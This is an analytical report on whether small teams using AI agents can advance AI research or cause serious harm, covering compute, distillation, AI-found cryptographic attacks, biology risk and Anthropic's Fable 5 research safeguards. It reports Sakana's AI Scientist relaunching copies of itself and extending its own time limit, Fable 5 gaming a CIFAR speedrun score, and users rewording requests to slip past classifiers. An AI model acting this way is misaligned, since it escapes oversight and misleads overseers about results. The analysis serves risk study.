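Frontier labs have large computing budgets for their agents as well as for their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of model calls a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A $5,000 academic grant would cover about eight days of the median researcher's use.

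Even OpenAI is short of compute, and it expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. In August the company restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the compute allocated to models in that class fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models used about 85 per cent of the freed compute, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting to run. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before, but the company's compute had grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

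Early access to new models may matter as much as the budget. Willison (2026) noticed that daily spending by OpenAI's median researcher stayed around $150 to $165 into July and then rose steeply. Willison thinks this was probably because employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The model was public by 6 September, when Willison was writing, so the head start may have been only about six weeks.

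Labs keep some models private for longer. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* mentions an internal model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access gives a lab time to learn how to use a model, and a large budget lets it apply what it has learned widely. Outsiders who get the model later have to work out the same methods themselves.

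The best outside evidence of the combined effect of these advantages is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

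When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may therefore be pulling ahead, but METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The company evidently believes that its rivals lack valuable know-how as well as its models and chips. A small team also lacks this know-how, unless it employs people who used to work at Anthropic.

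Outsiders also learn about private models late. In November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. This is evidence that compute will not soon limit the benefits of automated research, at least in a lab with a lot of compute. It is much weaker evidence about a team with eight GPUs.

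Google DeepMind's experience is less clear. In October, the lab found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to around 88 per cent of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI has contributed a lot without yet changing the overall pace, or if the pace changed after the October figures. Either way, private access to strong models and a huge number of chips does not guarantee a measurable speed-up.

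### What a startup did with a private model

A lab can also lend a private model to someone else. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an important open problem in quantum computing. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company ran its own research system on its own infrastructure, using copies of an Anthropic model that is not available to the public. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, accepted it. The system later improved the result twice while working on related problems.

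The conjecture is about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Most known dramatic speed-ups depend on a hidden pattern in the input. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether a quantum computer could also answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs by reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary one. They showed that it couldn't if a certain statement about polynomials is true.

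The statement concerns polynomials that take a string of zeros and ones and always give a value between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in that value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping the fourth bit changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The third bit's influence is only 0.01. The theorem guarantees that a low-degree polynomial whose value varies enough has at least one bit with substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can use this to predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without reading many bits.

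Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, points out that the theorem rules out a kind of speed-up that most experts already doubted, and does not change how anyone builds quantum computers. Proving it was still hard. A group at Stanford University had proved a special case only in August, and called the full proof "a huge result".

PSI's proof shows how far a startup can get when a lab supplies the model, but a proof needs no training runs. Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct, so the agents had a score, and the compute went into reasoning instead of experiments. The same access would help less with a pretraining idea that could be confirmed only on a large cluster. It is also unclear how much PSI's own system contributed, since a different loop with the same model might have found the proof too.

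This kind of access by small teams is relatively easy to control because Anthropic chose to provide the model. Access to open-weight models is harder to control.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best available models by about three months on average. The estimate is old, but it fits the speedrun results, where Kimi K3 matched Claude Opus 4.7 three months later. The gap varies a lot, though, and a model can catch up on a popular benchmark before it catches up on unfamiliar work.

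Open-weight models are further behind the labs' internal models than behind their public ones. If open-weight models are three months behind public ones, and public ones are six weeks behind internal ones, the total lag is four and a half months. If the whole frontier is moving at twice its old speed, as METR estimates Anthropic is, that lag equals nine months of progress at the old pace.

Running a large model costs money even though downloading it is free. Storing Kimi K2's trillion parameters in four bits each, which can make the model somewhat less accurate, takes 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven of them, and the usual choice would be a machine with eight. At $3 per GPU-hour, that machine costs $576 a day, slightly less than the median OpenAI researcher uses in model calls. It can run several agents at once, so it is a reasonable deal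 for a group that keeps it busy but a poor one for a hobbyist running one agent in the evenings.

Someone who needs to make only a few requests can pay a hosting company to run the model, which is much cheaper. But the host can then see the requests and refuse to serve the customer, so anyone trying to hide their work loses one of the main advantages of open weights.

Smaller models avoid both problems. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. MLExpert, the Qwen model trained for machine-learning engineering, is this size. Its experiments would still need compute, but the model could run on hardware that many people have at home.

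### Copying a better model

A developer of open-weight models can catch up faster through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The process has four steps:

1. Collect a large set of problems.
2. Have a stronger model, the teacher, write out solutions.
3. Discard the bad ones, ideally with a program that checks the answers.
4. Train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the rest.

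The student learns from worked solutions that nobody on the team may have been able to write.

A rough calculation shows why this appeals to small teams. Suppose the teacher writes 100,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each, or 500 million tokens in total. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they cost $5,000. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a student with 35 billion parameters would need

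6 × 35 × 10^9 × 500 × 10^6 ≈ 10^20 operations.

That is about 73 hours on one H100, or $220, although training would probably need the memory of several GPUs. A real project would cost more because the first attempt rarely works. An academic group could still afford the whole experiment, and almost all of the money would go toward the teacher's answers.

The results depend on how the developer trains the model. The Qwen model that Zhou and colleagues trained to copy Claude's work on 60 tasks got much worse at data science, while MLExpert, which learned from its own experiments as well as from copying, improved a great deal. The projects differ in too many ways to show which choice mattered most, but copying and then learning from experiments seems much more reliable than only copying a few dozen examples.

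Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. A team can copy only a model it can use, which rules out models that labs keep internal, and leading providers forbid customers from distilling their models into competing ones. A model trained only to imitate another also can't learn what that model doesn't know. It can go further through trial and error, but that takes more compute.

A group can also build a useful model cheaply without distillation. Mirendil-Base used no text generated by other models, though it cost up to $10 million. Distillation can spread an ability more widely, because one well-funded group can pay for the teacher's answers, train a student and release its weights for everyone else to use for free.

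### Reasons to think compute matters less

The Transformer's history is good evidence that small experiments can still find important ideas. Google's researchers trained the first Transformers in 2017 on one machine with eight GPUs, and the larger version took three and a half days. Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers had an advantage over LSTMs even in tiny models, and that this advantage grew enormously with scale. A small team would therefore have noticed the advantage but might have underestimated it.

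Some improvements also work equally well at any size. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four of the changes that developers had made to Transformers since 2017, efficiency fell by about the same factor at every scale they tested. Small experiments should be a good guide to changes like these. The gains are modest, but a method that cuts compute by even a third would save a lab tens of millions of dollars on a $100 million training run. Muon started in a hobbyist contest and was later used to train a trillion-parameter model. But improvements overlap, so a lab that already has dozens of similar tricks would gain less from a new one than its discoverer measured.

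*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another interpretation of Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found methods that favour large models because they were building ever larger models. If few people were looking for methods that help small models, the shortage of known ones is weak evidence that they don't exist. Agents make the search much cheaper. Magic's training recipe would be an early example, if its reported efficiency holds up.

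The evidence for scale-dependent progress also covers only part of AI development. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, yet in Karpathy's speedrun a volunteer's suggestion of a better dataset saved more time than the agent's 20 changes. Their study stops in 2023 and leaves out the training that teaches models to reason at length before they answer. They cite an estimate that this training was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Post-training is where small teams can best afford to experiment, as PostTrainBench showed.

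These are good reasons to expect small teams to make some valuable discoveries. But a team that finds a new training method usually cannot afford to show that it works on a frontier model. If the team publishes the method, the labs will probably be the first to learn whether it does.

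## Could a small team cause serious harm without advancing the frontier?

A team that wants to break a cipher needs one result that works, and it can sometimes check that result on an ordinary computer. It doesn't have to test its ideas on a frontier-sized model, so the shortage of compute that holds small teams back in AI research matters much less in cryptography and software security. In biology, the main limits are physical.

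### An expert discovery for $100,000

An attack on HAWK shows roughly what a discovery of this kind costs. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is genuine, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model needed about 60 hours to find, develop and verify an attack that seriously weakens HAWK. The model calls cost roughly $100,000.

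For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026).

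The one Anthropic researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography. The researcher mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas, while the agents did the mathematics. One agent dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second kept working on it, and the two eventually agreed that it worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations rarely recovered from such mistakes.

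At the expert rate of $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, $100,000 would pay for about 840 hours of a specialist's time, or five months of full-time work, so the agents were not very cheap. The result is worrying because specialists had two years to find the weakness and missed it. A small startup could afford the search, but an academic group with $5,000 of credits could not.

The average cost of a discovery is probably higher, because some searches fail. If one in ten searches succeeded, each discovery would cost $1 million. Anthropic describes the HAWK attack as one of the two strongest it had found, and its agents made only limited progress against several other algorithms. An outsider would also need access to a model as good as Mythos Preview, from a provider that allowed this kind of work.

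The other strong result, which cost about the same, concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a weakened, seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, and it doesn't affect the full cipher. Expertise still mattered here, because the model's first responses said AES was too well studied to improve on, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new.

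The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because Anthropic could run it and see whether it recovered the key. A criminal cares only about attacks that run, so a criminal's agents would always be able to score their work by running it, and agents are best at research that can be scored this way.

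### Two factoring records

In September 2026, two people used AI agents to set records in factoring, the problem whose difficulty protects RSA encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI startup Cognition, factored the 260-digit number RSA-260 with help from the company's Devin agents. According to kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical account in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the agents helped to rewrite open-source factoring software for GPUs, tune it and organise the computation. Lu published the account six days after the announcement. Before that, he had joked about using pencil and paper, and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting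 encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* had reported that the feat seemed not to have involved AI.

Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, whose name gives its length in bits instead of digits. He published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) and credited Claude. Weis is a researcher at Anthropic and used idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Claude helped adapt existing software, and the job took about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The table compares both records with the previous one, using figures from *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020).

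| Number | Length | Who | Computing | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 (2020) | 829 bits | A research team | 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors | A few months |
| RSA-260 (2026) | 862 bits | Eric Lu, Cognition | 4,900 GPU-days | About two weeks |
| RSA-896 (2026) | 896 bits | Stephen Weis, Anthropic | About 11,000 GPU-days | Ten days |

Lu puts the market price of the computing at $414,000. At the same price per GPU-day, RSA-896 would have cost about $925,000. Each record took one person and many GPUs, with about 350 running at a time for Lu and 1,100 for Weis. Cognition is outside the frontier labs, so a startup can do this, but someone without an employer's spare hardware would face a very large bill.

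Neither record relied on a new mathematical idea. Lu used the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size, and estimates that better engineering made its most expensive stage about ten times cheaper. A standard approximation shows how little that threatens modern keys. The cost of factoring a number N grows roughly as

cost ∝ exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

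This formula predicts that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, reasonably close to the actual 2.2. Cutting the work tenfold makes it possible to factor numbers only about 85 bits longer. Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits, and by the formula, factoring a 2,048-bit key would take 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years.

Factoring an old 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, or $28 million at Lu's prices. Mirendil or Recursive could pay that, though they seem unlikely to spend their investors' money this way. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that agents working with cryptographers had found a cheaper way to factor such keys and another way to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure against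 these attacks.

### The discoveries that labs are withholding

The most serious known findings came from inside the frontier labs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, working independently with models it had not released, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are mathematical, not the result of careless programming, and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

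This is some evidence that the most dangerous research still requires a frontier lab's models, but weaker evidence that it will continue to. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months of each other, which suggests that neither was just lucky and that other developers' models will do the same once they are as capable. Open-weight models trail the labs' internal ones by perhaps four and a half months, if the rough estimate in the previous section is right. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and slower organisations will presumably take longer. A small team with a downloaded model could therefore find one of these weaknesses while many systems are still exposed.

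The announcement may itself help people find weaknesses in common cryptography, because they now know that there are some to find. Mythos Preview initially treated attacking AES as hopeless and had to be persuaded otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI were presumably aware of this problem. They consulted the government about what to disclose and when, but they could hardly have urged everyone to change their cryptography without giving a reason.

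Some of the damage could also come later. Eisele points out that someone who saves an encrypted file today can read it years later if they get the private key. Moving to new standards protects future messages but not copies an attacker already has.

### What models can tell a would-be attacker

Developers worry most about what a few people could do in biology. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the capability levels at which AI companies said, as of December 2025, they would need stronger protections. Several of these levels concern small or inexperienced groups. Anthropic's policy refers to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and Meta's to "small cells" of people with low or moderate skills.

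Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that Fable 5, a public model, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not get anywhere else. This is the company's own assessment, but it was bad for business. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and in August it was still sending requests about subjects such as virology to a less capable model.

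Some people seem to be trying to cause serious harm with AI. In September, McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that Anthropic had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons. That description covers a wide range of users, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask the same question. A blocked account is also poor evidence that its owner had the skill or equipment to make a weapon.

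Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. State programmes already have laboratories and trained staff, so better advice might help them more than it would help an amateur. They are a more capable threat than a small team, but governments have other ways to watch and deter them.

### Why laboratory work is still hard

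The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory found little effect. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet plus the leading language models of the time. The participants attempted a series of tasks that simulated producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

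So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Active Site combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

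The models in the trial are more than a year old. Fable 5 might do better, particularly at diagnosing failed experiments from a photograph or a set of notes. But a beginner still has to know what to photograph and have the manual skill to follow the advice. Better advice also doesn't make cells grow faster, so a person at a bench may wait days to learn that one attempt has failed, whereas an agent can try a hundred versions of a program overnight.

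History also suggests that money and enthusiasm are poor substitutes for this kind of skill. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories, university-trained scientists and a large budget, and it repeatedly tried to carry out biological attacks. None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone, though the cult did kill people with a chemical weapon. By contrast, the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from one person, a specialist at an Army research institute who had worked with anthrax for years.

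These cases suggest that the most dangerous small team in biology is one that already has an expert and a laboratory. AI might speed up such a team's work or help it with an unfamiliar specialty. Far fewer people have this expertise and laboratory access than have a GPU, but the case of the Army specialist shows that someone whose employer trusts them can still be dangerous.

Automated laboratories could lower the physical barrier. Some companies use them to carry out experiments for remote customers, and METR's collection of policies mentions that a future model might be able to use one without human help. The customer would then need much less manual skill. But the company would see the order and could refuse it, as could a supplier of custom DNA, so the customer would risk getting caught.

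### Biology models from universities

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences matter here as well as chatbots. They learn from these sequences much as language models are trained on text, and they can predict the effect of a mutation or propose a new sequence. Most come from outside the frontier labs, often from universities, and many have weights that anyone can download.

One of the largest is Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute built with Nvidia, Stanford University and others, and released in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter, that comes to

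6 × 40 × 10^9 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations,

or about seven times the training compute of GPT-3. At $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost around $4.6 million. An ordinary academic group couldn't train such a model without a partner like Nvidia, but it can use the finished one for very little.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data so that the model would be bad at designing them. Omitting data is a fairly weak protection for an open-weight model, since other people can train it further. Epoch AI examined 375 biology models in early 2025 and found that only about 3 per cent had any safeguards. Many of the models it examined do nothing dangerous, however, and a model that predicts how well a crop enzyme tolerates heat hardly needs a safeguard.

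Designs from these models can work. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The work took experts and a well-equipped laboratory. Only experiments could show which designs worked, so someone without a laboratory could not have told the 16 from the rest.

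### Is danger cheap?

The argument that a small team could cause serious harm with little money is strongest for software, because finding a flaw and testing an attack can cost little more than model calls and electricity. The team doesn't need to discover anything new. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The agent helped to break into networks, choose which data to steal and write the ransom notes.

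In that case a very small actor did real harm, but the criminal used an agent to do familiar things faster, which is not automated research in any useful sense. The discoveries in this section are automated research with no documented harm. HAWK was not in use when Anthropic broke it, the factored RSA numbers protected nobody's data, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their December findings are not an immediate threat. So far, the documented harm has come from AI labour applied to known methods, and the people behind the impressive research either reported what they found or had nothing to exploit.

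The lack of public cases may partly reflect the fact that someone who finds a serious weakness and plans to use it will not publish it. The lack is therefore only modestly reassuring, though it is more reassuring in biology, where a successful attack would be hard to miss.

Defenders can use the same tools, and they often get to use them first. The labs test their strongest models before release, and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, more than a month before publishing it. As a result, the flawed scheme never became a standard. A criminal who found the same weakness and waited until banks had adopted HAWK could have done much more harm. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

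Finding a problem first helps defenders only if somebody can fix it. Software companies can release a fix in days, although Anthropic says models are already finding bugs faster than people can sort and fix them. Replacing cryptography takes much longer, even for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have strong reasons to hurry. In biology, defenders may have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and AI shortens only part of that work. Defenders also have to deal with every weakness, including those in old equipment whose maker no longer exists, because an attacker needs only one that nobody has fixed.

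Small teams do some of this defensive work. A university group auditing a neglected cipher would use the same model and the same loop as a criminal trying to break it. Anthropic thinks many ciphers in current use have received too little scrutiny, and its researchers say they are reaching the limits of their knowledge. Outside specialists could check the results faster. Keeping all small teams away from capable models would therefore also leave some weaknesses for less scrupulous people to find.

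### Careless experiments

A well-meaning team could do damage by letting an agent run without enough isolation. Sakana AI saw a mild version of this in 2024 while testing its first AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. In one run, it edited its own code so that it kept launching new copies of itself. In others, it hit a time limit and tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Sakana AI recommended that users run the system in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, with restricted internet access.

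Teams vary widely in how much they restrict their research agents. Anthropic ran its HAWK agents in a sandbox, and Prime Intellect's agents could connect only to the model they ran on. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents their own virtual computers, but with access to the open web, since research often requires it. Autoresearch runs with the agent's permission checks switched off, and many of its users probably run it on a machine that also holds their passwords and email. That setup is unlikely to cause trouble if the agent only tunes a small language model, but it would be reckless for an agent looking for ways to break into software.

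A hobbyist could cheaply isolate an agent in an afternoon by running it on a separate rented machine with a spending cap, a list of permitted websites and no personal accounts. This would stop many accidents. Monitoring is harder because agents can write far more than one person can read. A second model can read the logs, as Prime Intellect's did every hour, but it costs extra and can miss things.

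Careless publication is another risk. Anthropic spent weeks consulting HAWK's designers, academics, companies and the US government before it released its attack on HAWK. Academic cryptographers and security researchers are used to warning the people affected before they publish. Lu posted the factors of RSA-260 online because the result was exciting, and this put nobody at risk. But a machine-learning hobbyist whose agent finds an attack like the one on HAWK might not know whom to warn, and might post it online for the same reason.

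Few small companies have publicly committed to any rules. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published frontier safety policy. Nearly all were large developers or technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The clearest exception was Magic, the startup that later reported the $0.5 million training run. In its policy, Magic names automated AI research, cyberattacks, self-replicating AI and possibly biological weapons as threats, and promises detailed tests for them before it deploys a frontier coding model. METR found that the policy included conditions for halting development but not deployment.

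Sakana AI, Prime Intellect and Intology were not on the list, although all three were already building or testing automated researchers. Recursive and Mirendil had not yet launched publicly, so the list can't show whether they have adopted a policy since. A company without a published policy isn't necessarily careless, and Prime Intellect's experiments were better controlled than most, but outsiders have no promise to hold these companies to. Half of the twelve policies that METR examined treat automated AI research as a danger that calls for extra precautions once a model becomes good enough at it, and Recursive and Mirendil both plan to build their business on reaching that point.

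## What do model providers permit, detect and refuse?

Most small teams rent the models that run their agents, so they have to follow the provider's rules even if they have no safety policy of their own. Most of those rules concern hacking, weapons and copying the model. Anthropic added a rule about AI research when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Other AI developers objected so strongly that the company changed the rule within two days.

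### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners and sold Fable 5 to everyone else. Fable 5 came with *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check each request for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a question about hacking or biology, Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

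Requests for help with building frontier language models got no such notice. Anthropic explained this only in section 1.5 of a 319-page document about the two models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less well than it could. Anthropic listed three ways it could weaken the answer: altering the prompt before the model read it, using steering vectors (which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or attaching a small set of extra parameters that change how the model behaves.

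Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The limits could affect a much larger share of those organisations' own traffic. If they produced 0.1 per cent of all traffic, that share would be about 30 per cent (0.03 / 0.1). AI developers probably use Claude more heavily than the average customer, so the real share may have been much lower.

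Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models attributes this to the company's worry about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, but a contract mainly restrains people who intend to honour it, whereas a technical limit also works on people who don't.

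Anthropic's point about safeguards is reasonable, since few developers have published a safety policy. But the classifier's result depends on the topic of a request, not the customer's precautions, so careful and reckless developers get the same treatment.

It is harder to say how urgent the danger was. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. These conclusions are consistent with the safeguard, because a model can speed up research without replacing anyone. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration makes the concern look better founded than it did in June.

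### Why researchers objected

Much of the anger was about the secrecy. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that a model which becomes less intelligent without telling the user is itself misaligned. Lambert accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for biology and hacking, and asked why it did not use the same kind for AI research.

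With the hidden safeguard in place, a researcher could no longer tell why an answer was bad. If Fable 5 wrote training code that failed, the idea might be wrong, the model might have made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic might have weakened the model. Affected users also would not have reported the classifier's mistakes, because they would not have known about them. Anthropic's system card lists undermining research at other AI developers among the harms a misaligned model might cause, and the safeguard deliberately produced a mild version of this harm.

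Critics also disliked the vague boundary between frontier development and other research. For example, testing whether removing dangerous texts from the training data makes a model safer requires building a pretraining pipeline, which Anthropic gave as an example of a restricted task. Anthropic said the limits were narrow, but nobody outside the company could check whether they covered a particular safety project.

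A third group of objections was about power, and a visible notice does not address them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried. The frontier would keep advancing, and Anthropic's lead over everyone else would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy gave support to people who see AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Will Brown of Prime Intellect told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

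Some of these critics had a commercial interest. Behnam Neyshabur, who complained that concentrating such capabilities slows down science, had co-founded Mirendil to sell automated AI research. Anthropic had an interest too, because the rule hindered its competitors. Whether the rule reduces risk depends on whether Anthropic is safer than the developers the rule slows down.

### The visible rule

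On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize", a spokesperson said. By the next day, the company had rewritten section 1.5. Flagged requests would now fall back to an Opus model, as biology and hacking requests already did.

The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false alarms. Visible safeguards are probably easier to get around, because a user can reword a request until the notice disappears, whereas a slightly worse answer is a much less clear sign that a safeguard is active. A provider can compensate by making the classifier more sensitive, but it then blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic seems to expect such probing, because it charges customers for some blocked requests in order to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards".

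The current rule covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the restricted work as a narrow set of tasks. Its examples are:

- distributed training infrastructure, the software that spreads one training run over many chips
- the design of AI chips
- kernels, the small programs that run directly on a chip, for certain non-standard chips.

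Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples. The list is not complete, though, so Anthropic may still restrict them.

These requests now fall back to Opus 5, so a blocked customer loses little. Opus 5 came second to Fable 5 in Prime Intellect's speedrun test, and the two were close after the first day. A customer who switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have done worse on this task than one who accepted the fallback.

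An agent running overnight can trigger a fallback by opening a paper its owner has never seen, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, and the original request can trigger the classifier again. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation stops until a person steps in. Customers who use Fable through the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

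### What the rule lets through

Prime Intellect's speedrun test helps show how far the rule reaches, because Fable 5 spent more than eight days working to improve an optimizer, which is AI research by any ordinary definition. Prime Intellect mentions no fallback in its article, which is some evidence that none occurred but not proof. Its Fable 5 agents ran in Claude Code. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Code records a change of model in a separate log entry and not in the answer itself, so someone who did not look for these entries could miss them. Prime Intellect has published the full traces of its runs, so anyone can search them.

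A second speedrun supports the same conclusion. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, the research group Fulcrum asked three models to shorten the time that one A100 GPU needs to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.978 seconds to 1.828 by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones only near the end. People had used this trick on larger images for years, but not in this contest. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the earlier record. Fulcrum doesn't mention any fallbacks either.

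The Fulcrum run also shows why a provider might misjudge what its model is doing. Fable 5 moved some of the work outside the timed part of the program, looked for unusually fast machines, and left the GPU idle for 60 seconds before each timed run to cool it. The scoring program recorded a 22 per cent improvement, which fell to 7.6 per cent after Fulcrum removed these tricks.

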